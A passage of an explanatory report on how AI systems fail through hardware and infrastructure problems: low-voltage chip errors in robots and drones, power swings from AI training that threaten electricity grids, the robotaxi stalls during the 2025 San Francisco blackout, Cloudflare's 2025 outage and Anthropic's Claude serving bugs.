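Xie and colleagues also tested the remedies in simulation on four other robot models. Clamping and rotation saved an average of 50.7% of the computing energy in OpenVLA and RoboFlamingo, which they treated as planners. Clamping and variable voltage saved 39.3% in Octo and RT-1, which they treated as controllers. They tested each model separately because few openly available systems combine a planner and a controller. The results support the remedies, but they don't show whether the factor of 5,000 applies to other agents.

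Unlike the planner in JARVIS-1, OpenVLA produces robot actions directly from images and instructions, so a bad output need not misdirect hundreds of later steps. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design common in newer robot models, in which a slower language model interprets the scene and a smaller part generates the movements. It cites NVIDIA's figure of 10.9 complete calculations a second for one such model, GR00T N1.6. If the language model runs each time, it can replace a bad interpretation within about a tenth of a second. Its large internal values could still make its arithmetic fragile.

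### A drone without a language model

By contrast, a small drone can navigate without a language planner. *FortiSky* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied drones whose reinforcement-learning model chooses each movement from sensor data. As the voltage fell to 0.76 times the chip's normal minimum, the success rate declined gradually from about 90% to 80%. The drones often found their way despite the errors, but their detours took more time and energy. In the earlier study *BERRY* (2023), the longer flights used more energy than the processor saved at lower voltage.

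These errors came from memory, which Xie and colleagues had assumed to be safe. At a low voltage, certain memory cells return the wrong bit every time, and the faulty cells differ from chip to chip. One word of memory can contain several bad bits, too many for standard error-correcting code to fix. The assumption is reasonable for the design in *CREATE*, where only the arithmetic units run at the lower voltage. A designer who also lowered the memory voltage to save more energy would need different protection.

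Wan and colleagues trained the drone's model on the low-voltage chip itself, so that it learned to work with that chip's errors. Processing energy fell by a factor of 3.73, but total mission energy fell by only 14.6%, because a drone also needs power to stay in the air.

Protection can also use up the energy saved by lowering the voltage. According to *VAP* (2024), saving hardware checkpoints during flight made a drone's computer almost four times slower to respond. The drone had to fly more slowly to avoid obstacles, and the same trip took 61% more energy. Protecting each part of the software according to its vulnerability added less than 1%.

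## Power swings and power loss in AI data centres

Training a large language model can disturb the electricity supply of a whole region, because thousands of processors raise and lower their power demand together. Faults on the grid can also disrupt data centres. A power-line fault lasting less than a tenth of a second has led data centres to drop more than a thousand megawatts of demand and stay off the grid for hours.

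### Why training demand rises and falls in step

In each training step, the GPUs calculate gradients at close to full power, then all pause to exchange them. Much of the arithmetic circuitry is idle during the exchange, so power demand drops across all the GPUs at about the same time. Saving a checkpoint causes a similar pause.

Suppose one training job runs on 100,000 accelerators with a maximum power of 1 kilowatt each. They draw 90% of their maximum while computing (90 megawatts, or MW, in total) and 30% while exchanging gradients (30 MW). The site's power demand therefore drops suddenly by 60 MW and rises again by the same amount a moment later.

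The same accelerators could instead run small prediction jobs for thousands of customers, including the railway's crack detector. Each would still switch between 90% and 30%, but independently of the others. If each spent half its time at each level, the total would average 60 MW and typically stray from that by only about 0.1 MW (0.3 kilowatts × √100,000), because the ups and downs would mostly cancel out. Demand may still rise when customers start work in the morning, but over minutes or hours. A text service that answers many separate users should behave more like these prediction jobs than like training.

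*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre about the size of the one in the illustration. Its 83,000 GPUs can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts each, or about 100 MW together. Meta had already reported instant power fluctuations of tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3, which it said stretched the limits of the power grid. They occurred when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or an exchange of data, and when a whole job started or stopped.

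### The frequencies that worry utilities

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA recorded the power demand of a large training job on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They found that a GPU can draw close to its rated maximum while computing and close to its idle power while communicating. These drops in power can come more than once a second or only once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the energy in the recorded swings lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or between one swing every five seconds and three swings a second.

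The rhythm matters because a grid has natural frequencies of its own. Its generators contain heavy rotors, and the power lines between them act somewhat like springs. Repeated small pushes at a natural frequency can build up a large oscillation, as they do on a playground swing. In a simple system with a damping ratio of 0.05, a push at the natural frequency has about ten times the effect of a steady push of the same strength. Choukse and colleagues distinguish three ranges:

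| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 hertz | Distant parts of the grid, joined by long transmission lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 hertz | Generators in the same power plant or in neighbouring ones |
| About 7 to more than 100 hertz | Sections of a turbine shaft, which twist against each other |

The recorded swings overlap with the first two ranges. The researchers also warn that the swings are close to the natural frequencies of turbine shafts, where resonance could cause metal fatigue or break the shaft, but they put the lowest of those frequencies at about 7 hertz. Abrupt swings also contain faster components. For example, a perfect square wave at 1 hertz has a component at 7 hertz that is one-seventh as large as the main one. Shaft damage therefore seems a less direct risk than oscillation between power plants or regions, although one-seventh of a very large swing could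 still matter.

For comparison, they cite a faulty power plant in Florida that set off an oscillation in January 2019, with a driving force of about 200 MW. The oscillation stopped only when operators took the unit out of service, and it caused no serious disruption. A large training job could exert a larger force. The researchers say that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing, but they support this with the same 2019 reference they use for the Florida plant. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, provides better evidence in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). It reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for operators to respond to.

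A utility may limit how fast a customer's demand rises or falls, how far it may fluctuate within a second, and how much of the fluctuation falls within a critical range of frequencies. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, at most 20% of the fluctuation's energy may lie between 0.1 and 20 hertz. Slower changes also matter because, according to NVIDIA, power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

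The company training the model would probably see nothing wrong, because the job gets all the power it needs and its training loss falls as expected. The first signs of the power swings would appear on the utility's instruments or as flickering lights in other buildings.

### Filler work, power floors and batteries

One remedy is to run extra work on the GPUs while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that monitors each GPU's activity and, when that activity drops, starts matrix multiplications whose only purpose is to use electricity. Firefly can raise a GPU's power to 100% of the rated maximum.

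To smooth swings at 20 hertz, Firefly would need to start filler work every 50 milliseconds, but the GPU's reliable power readings take 100 milliseconds. Firefly instead reads faster activity counters every millisecond, which occupies a considerable number of CPU cores. Training slowed by less than 5%. Firefly also adds a new way for training to crash, because the filler program shares part of the GPU's software environment with the training program, and a fault in one can bring down the other.

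The second remedy builds the smoothing into the GPU. On NVIDIA's GB200, an operator can set a minimum power level (the floor), limits on how fast power rises and falls, and a delay before the GPU leaves the floor when work stops. With a floor of 65%, the 100,000 accelerators in the illustration would swing between 90 and 65 MW, a drop of 25 MW instead of 60. With a floor of 90%, the swing would disappear, but the accelerators would draw an extra 60 MW during every exchange.

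When the researchers simulated a 90% power floor using the recording from the real job, energy use rose by 10.5%. The illustration gives the same increase if the accelerators spend one-seventh of their time exchanging gradients. The researchers' test on physical GB200 hardware used a simple on-off workload instead of real training.

The GB200's power smoothing feature can't meet every utility's limit by itself. Its highest power floor is 90% of the rated maximum, and power can briefly overshoot to 110%, so it can still vary by 20%. If a utility allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the job could exceed the limit. Frequent smoothing also uses up the feature's limited life, which a counter in the GPU tracks. Choukse and colleagues expect the feature to last reasonably well compared with the usual five-year life of a GPU, but they have no long-term data.

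The third remedy, energy storage, avoids burning power for no purpose. A battery or capacitor in each rack charges while the GPUs exchange data and discharges while they compute. This steadies demand on the grid and lowers its peaks.

Storage is much better suited to smoothing the regular swings than the start or end of a job. Suppose the accelerators in the illustration compute for six seconds and then exchange gradients for one second. Their average demand is about 81 MW, so the storage has to absorb 51 MW for one second, or about 14 kilowatt-hours. If the job then stops and the utility lets demand fall by only 10 MW a minute, the storage has to absorb about 5,500 kilowatt-hours, nearly 400 times as much. Storage on that scale would be expensive and would sit unused most of the time.

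The researchers therefore recommend storage for the regular swings and the GPUs' own controls for starts and stops, though they tested the storage only in simulation. As a last resort, they propose a system that monitors the data centre for dangerous frequencies, slows the GPUs if it detects one, and disconnects equipment if that fails. The company training the model would notice a disconnection at once.

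### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The grid can also lose the load from data centres that are working normally. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an event in the eastern United States on 10 July 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults on power lines clear by themselves, but this one didn't. The first fault and the failed reconnection attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

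Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, but the voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres protect their servers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies, most of which contain batteries. A typical battery system takes over at once and returns the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Other systems use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and someone usually has to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

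Some data centres also count the dips, and typically switch their load to backup power after three in one minute. The load stays there until someone reconnects it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW, and did not return for hours.

When demand drops suddenly, generators briefly receive more mechanical power than the grid takes from them, so they speed up and the frequency rises. In the incident NERC reviewed, frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports it. NERC judged that neither reached a dangerous level.

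Apart from the arrester, the equipment seems to have worked as its owners intended. The line's protection cleared every fault correctly, and the data centres protected their servers. The large loss happened because two timers interacted, one that kept reconnecting the line and one that counted dips. If the attempts to reconnect had been further apart, the count might not have reached three within a minute. NERC advises grid companies to consider this when they set their automatic switches.

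NERC found that all of the lost load was data-centre-type load, but it doesn't break that load down by use. The event is therefore evidence about data centres in general, and provides little evidence about AI training in particular. A power supply would react the same way to a dip whether its servers were training a language model or storing files.

Later events in the same area were at least as large. According to PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW disconnected after a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. PJM's total demand fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

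In the 2026 event, data centres disconnected in two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW of load, which raised the voltage so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected. These figures add up to more than the total, perhaps because some load returned between the waves. Data centres that disconnect to protect themselves can therefore cause others to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems.

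### Rules for large computing loads

Grid engineers have faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, many of which used to disconnect during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines on how long such plants should stay connected. The ability to stay connected during a disturbance is called ride-through. No comparable rule yet applies to data centres across the United States.

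On 4 May 2026, NERC sent grid companies an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". NERC asks them to collect data on how fast a data centre's demand can change and what the site is used for, listing training and inference (running a finished model) separately. Converting a data warehouse to AI training should trigger a new study. The companies should also install fault recorders and, where possible, test new sites with the voltage 10% above and below normal.

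Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the alert's advice. The action on preventing load loss excludes reductions that customers initiate, such as the July 2024 event, when customers' own equipment disconnected 1,500 MW. For such cases, NERC asks grid companies to study the possible losses and to work with data centres on ride-through where they can.

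The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) went further on 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection. Its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) requires NERC to propose binding standards by the end of 2026 and submit a plan for a second phase by 1 March 2027. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* quotes NERC's president as saying that data centres in Virginia and Texas had "responded to, and amplified, grid instability".

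The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's draft in May had set the limits at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, so the rules would no longer cover smaller sites. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

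The first phase has no minimum ride-through requirement. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027, so the rule most relevant to the 2024 and 2026 disconnections will come last.

### What a power cut interrupts

In July 2024 the data centres moved to backup power, and NERC's review mentions no interruption of the services they ran. A power cut stops a model if the backup fails or runs out. Backup batteries usually last only until a generator starts, and the servers also depend on cooling equipment that is sensitive to voltage dips.

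An outage is mostly a nuisance for the crack detector because each photograph is a separate job. The program loses only its work on the photographs in progress, and it can resume with the first unscored one when the power returns.

When the power fails, a training run loses all progress since its last checkpoint. On 100,000 accelerators, losing 15 minutes of work wastes 25,000 accelerator-hours. Restarting takes more time, and could take longer still if the utility limits how fast the data centre can increase its demand.

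A failure in a small part of the building can have nearly the same effect. Ardestani and colleagues describe five buildings with four data halls each and three main switchboards per hall, or 60 switchboards in all. Losing one would cut power to roughly a sixtieth of the site, but it would stop a training job that used every GPU. Even a mild power shortage can slow many accelerators. When a power panel or switchboard nears its limit, Meta lowers the power limit of all the accelerators connected to it, because a single slow rack would hold back the whole job anyway.

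A text service doesn't depend on all its GPUs in this way. If a sixtieth of them fail, the rest can keep processing requests, perhaps more slowly, and the company may be able to send requests to another site. If the whole service goes down, the maintenance office sees an error message instead of a report, so someone there knows it failed and can request the report again later.

The repair agent can leave more work unfinished when it loses power. For example, it might close the line but lose power before ordering a crew. The signalling computer has its own electricity supply, so it still shows the line as properly closed and raises no alarm. The agent's operators know it is down, but the train controllers may not know that nobody is coming to repair the track. After a restart, the agent needs a saved record of its completed actions, or it may order the same crew twice.

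Because of how agents work, a power cut can leave their tasks half finished, but no published study appears to have measured how often this happens or how well agents resume those tasks.

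## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A power cut can also disrupt agents that run on batteries. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped at dark intersections and in traffic lanes, where some blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance. Nobody has reported a power fault inside the cars, such as the low voltage that causes errors in a robot's chip.

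### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

According to the utility, PG&E (2025), the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 homes and businesses. Other counts are slightly lower. Mission Local (2025) reported 125,558 from PG&E's outage map at 5:41 p.m., and *New report shows what caused San Francisco's blackout in December* (Rodríguez, 2026) gives 120,000.

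Waymo published its first full explanation three days after the blackout, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On 9 January it declined to tell California's Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it gave the commission some of the numbers in a filing (Waymo, 2026). The city's transport agency replied on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reprints the mayor's text messages to Waymo, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained. No federal agency appears to have published findings on the incident.

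| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights are already dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote help rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
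| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all cars have pulled over or are heading back | Mass Transit |

The Chronicle's reporting supports the time Waymo gave for stopping service, which the newspaper rounds to 6 p.m. Mission Local reports that the public heard about the stoppage only after 7 p.m. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except in areas that still had no power.

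Waymo says its cars "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that Saturday. The figure comes from Waymo alone and probably counts crossings, so a signal that many cars passed would be counted many times. Waymo also reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., when 829 of its cars were there for at least some of the time. Some news and official accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but at most 829 could have done so.

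The two figures can't be combined into a failure rate. Some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, for example when a car was stuck in ordinary traffic. A car that waited half an hour at a dark signal and then drove across may also count as a successful crossing.

### A queue for human help

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then goes in turn. If the software has low confidence that the car may proceed, the car sends a confirmation request to a remote worker and waits for the answer. Remote workers send guidance but do not steer the car. During a local outage, only a few cars send requests, and workers usually answer quickly.

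On 20 December, many cars sent requests to remote staff at about the same time. Waymo (2026) says that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at a time in February for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. It has not published how many requests they can handle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that none of seven companies, including Waymo, would say how often their remote staff intervene.

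A hypothetical example shows why the delays grew so fast. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 80 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute, and the staff can answer 12. Sometimes 15 may arrive in a minute, but the staff soon catch up. When the power fails, each car starts asking every 20 minutes. That makes 40 requests a minute, and because the staff can still answer only 12, the queue grows by 28 a minute. After ten minutes, 280 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait about 23 minutes.

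The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car doesn't send another request. It levels off when only 240 cars are still driving, since 240 cars that each send a request every 20 minutes send 12 a minute, the most the staff can answer. The other 560 cars are then standing still, and each wait lasts about 47 minutes.

Recovery is also slow. If requests dropped back to 10 a minute after the first ten minutes, the staff could reduce the queue by only two cars a minute, and clearing all 280 would take 140 minutes. Doubling the staff would not have prevented the queue, because they could have answered only 24 of the 40 requests arriving each minute.

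This kind of safeguard works as long as cars run into trouble independently. The blackout caused many cars to have trouble at once, much as a training job makes thousands of GPUs pause together. The cars all run the same software, so they follow the same rule at a dark signal. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but each can decide to go without anyone's permission.

Waiting cars can also create more work for the same staff, because they hold up the traffic behind them, which may include other Waymo cars, and a jammed intersection is harder to judge than a clear one. Waymo acknowledges that the delayed answers contributed to congestion, though it says the streets were already disorderly and the outage was the main cause of the gridlock. The share of the congestion caused by its cars is unknown.

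Waymo has not fully explained why the requests surged at about 5 p.m. Its representatives told a hearing in March that the cars handled the early stages of the outage but sent more requests as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The number of customers without power had peaked two hours earlier, so dusk or heavier traffic may have played a part. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to remote staff. Waymo has since attributed the delays to the backlog of requests and has not mentioned lost connections.

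### When the helpers are overloaded too

The stopped cars had their hazard lights flashing, so people noticed the failure at once, but they had trouble reaching anyone who could fix it. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline.

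Dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. At 5:32 p.m. they sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire engines. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

There had been an earlier warning. SFMTA describes an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

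The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports were about more than one car. In seven incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city believes it missed many cases because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. People may also report stalled cars more readily during a blackout, so the comparison with the previous week is only rough.

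Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A long queue of help requests would explain part of this, since it takes time to clear. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to the depot may have had to cross more dark intersections and request help again. Parking the cars at the nearest safe spot would have led to fewer requests but left passengers short of their destinations in the dark.

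The backlog doesn't explain all the problems with the cars. The firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge. The director of the city's emergency department also told the March hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Waymo, however, reported no notable issues at dark signals in the first hours.

### Stopping is an action

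If the railway switches off its crack detector, it stops producing labels and obstructs nobody. Switching off 800 detectors would delay 800 inspections, but the detectors would not obstruct one another. The railway might have to keep trains off unchecked track, but its staff would decide that.

A robotaxi can't stop producing output in this way, because it always takes up road space. When it stands still, other people have to drive around it, wait or move it. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is. It does little harm at the kerb, but in the middle of an intersection it can hold up traffic in four directions.

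Safety also depends on how many other cars have stopped. Drivers can usually get round one stationary car, but several may block the street. Six Waymo cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine. A car's own camera images can't show that hundreds of others are about to stop too, and only the company can monitor the whole fleet.

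A car in trouble should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means parking at the side of the road. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars do this if they lose contact with remote staff for too long. The office points out that the car must then be able to pull over without the help it requested. In a traffic jam there may be no free kerb, and a car that creeps into a junction to look for one may end up in a worse place.

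Stalled driverless cars are easy to move if they have a steering wheel and pedals. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says the city's emergency crews have moved many of them using these controls. It warns that cars built without human controls would need towing, which could be a much bigger problem if a whole fleet failed during an earthquake.

### Careful cars and a blocked city

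Waymo's defence is that the cars behaved cautiously in a situation that few had prepared for. They crossed dark signals thousands of times, and in its filing the city complains of obstruction and delay but mentions no collisions. Over 96% of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a single car at a single intersection, because a wrong guess could injure someone. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without requesting confirmation.

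The city responds, with good reason, that the fleet obstructed emergency services when people needed them most. The 96% figure does not measure how long the cars were stopped, so a car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drove away would count as a success. The remaining stops, at least 63, ended only when someone came to retrieve the car. The city says its first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knows of two.

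Both accounts can be true. The rule was reasonable for one car, and Waymo says it introduced the rule when its fleet was much smaller. But it kept the rule as the fleet grew, without enough staff or a quick way to switch the rule off. Waymo had been detecting dark signals for about five hours before the requests surged, which seems long enough to have changed its approach. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

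### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and notify its cars. A car that meets a dark signal there no longer needs to request confirmation, according to Waymo's product director, whom Wang (2026) quotes in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An internal alarm also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo told the city that it has given its emergency hotline staff more training and now sorts problems by urgency.

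In the invented example, the first change would help far more than extra staff. If three-quarters of the cars' new requests disappeared, the total would fall from 40 a minute to about 18, and if nearly all disappeared, the staff could cope again. But the cars would cross dark intersections without human confirmation, so any flaw in how they decide to cross would affect the whole fleet. Human confirmation can also fail. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

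The change also helps only with dark traffic lights. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say how many remote workers it has per car, or when it would have enough to respond faster. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some ran out of battery while idling and that they blocked traffic for hours. A stopped car still uses electricity, so it can wait safely only for a limited time.

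Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The smaller fleet meant fewer cars could get stuck, but two still stopped, one of them in a flooded intersection where it blocked traffic.

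## Two software failures: a crash at Cloudflare and degraded answers at Anthropic

Waymo's cars got stuck at the same time partly because they all ran the same software. A large internet company's servers also run the same software, so one bad file can stop them all within minutes. This happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites. In August and September 2025, software bugs at Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, made some of Claude's answers worse without stopping the service. Both companies published detailed accounts.

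### How a bot detector stopped websites

Cloudflare uses a conventional machine-learning model to score each request that passes through its network. The score indicates whether the request probably came from a person or an automated program (a bot), and website owners can use it to block bots. The model uses about 60 features, or individual traits of a request. Cloudflare lists these in a feature file and sends a fresh version to all its machines every few minutes so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

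According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query builds this file from the column names in a certain table. The query didn't specify which database to look in, which had never mattered because the results covered only one. Then engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the underlying tables, which contain the same columns. The query began returning duplicates, and the feature file grew.

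The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserves memory for up to 200 features. The new file exceeded that limit. The proxy did not handle the resulting error, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw an error page.

Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. It says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Either the file grew more than threefold, or it already listed features that the model wasn't using.

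| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Websites start to return errors (Cloudflare gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two internal services to an older version of the proxy |
| 13:37 | Now confident that the feature file is the trigger, they work on restoring an earlier version |
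| 14:24 | They stop sending out new files and confirm that an old one works |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place worldwide, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The Cloudflare failure was obvious within minutes. ThousandEyes (2025), an outside monitoring service, recorded errors from about 11:30, and they soon affected a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks. Cloudflare's engineers still needed about two hours to find the cause.

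### Why the errors came and went

Every five minutes, the query ran on one machine in a database cluster, and the new permissions were reaching those machines gradually. It produced a bad file if the machine already had the new permissions and a good file otherwise, so bad files became more likely as the permissions spread. The proxies crashed when they received a bad file and recovered after a good one.

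An internal bug rarely behaves like this, so the engineers first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, then went down by coincidence, making an attack seem more likely. Eventually every machine in the cluster had the new permissions, and the failure became constant.

Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash when it received the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away many real people, while other websites were unaffected. The same fault in the model's input had crashed one version of the proxy and made the other silently produce wrong scores. At 13:05 the engineers moved two services to the older version because the damage there was smaller.

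To end the outage, Cloudflare stopped producing new files, put an earlier one into the distribution queue and restarted the proxies. Customers then tried to log in to its control panel all at once. The backlog of logins and the repeated attempts overloaded the panel until about 15:30, much as requests from Waymo's cars had overwhelmed the remote staff.

Any program that reads a list into a fixed amount of memory can fail this way. The bot detector's weights played no part in the crash. The damage was large because the proxy could not pass on a request without a score. If the railway's crack detector crashed for the same reason, the morning shift would have no list of cracks, but the trains' signals would still work.

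Cloudflare could have contained the fault with a simple check that rejected any file with more than 200 features and kept using the last good one. The company says it will check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users. It also plans to add more switches that can turn off a single software feature across its whole network.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces Claude's worse answers to three bugs in the serving software, which distributes requests among machines and runs the model on them. The bugs overlapped in time.

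| Bug | Model | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 16 September (18 September on Amazon's platform) | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted token choice | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted token choice | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | Not published |
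| Compiler fault (probable) | Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Not published |

The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Those servers were meant for inputs of up to a million tokens, and they gave worse answers to short requests. Anthropic doesn't explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread requests among servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 16% two days later.

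About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. If one request in 100 were misrouted at random, a user who sent 36 requests would have about a 30% chance of being affected. The actual errors were concentrated among certain users, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before. Some users therefore had a whole conversation with a misconfigured server.

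The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug also affected the choice of tokens. Claude normally calculates a probability for every possible next token, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches 99% or 99.9%, and draws one of them at random. Suppose the railway's report writer works the same way and is about to write the location of a crack. It assigns a probability of 90% to "41", 6% to "14" and 3.5% to "4". These add up to 99.5%, so it draws from those three and usually writes "41".

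Finding the most likely tokens exactly takes time when their probabilities are spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method. In theory, it could miss only tokens near the bottom of the list, which hardly matter. But a fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most likely token. The report writer would then choose between "14" and "4", and would write "14" about 63% of the time.

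The compiler fault had been there before August. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later found that one part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens as most likely. In August they corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary but had also been hiding the compiler fault.

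That fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It could also appear or vanish depending on which calculations ran before and after it, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic now uses the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

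### Why tests and complaints did not settle it

Users began to complain in early August. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. On 12 September, it announced on its status page *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes and put fixes in place.

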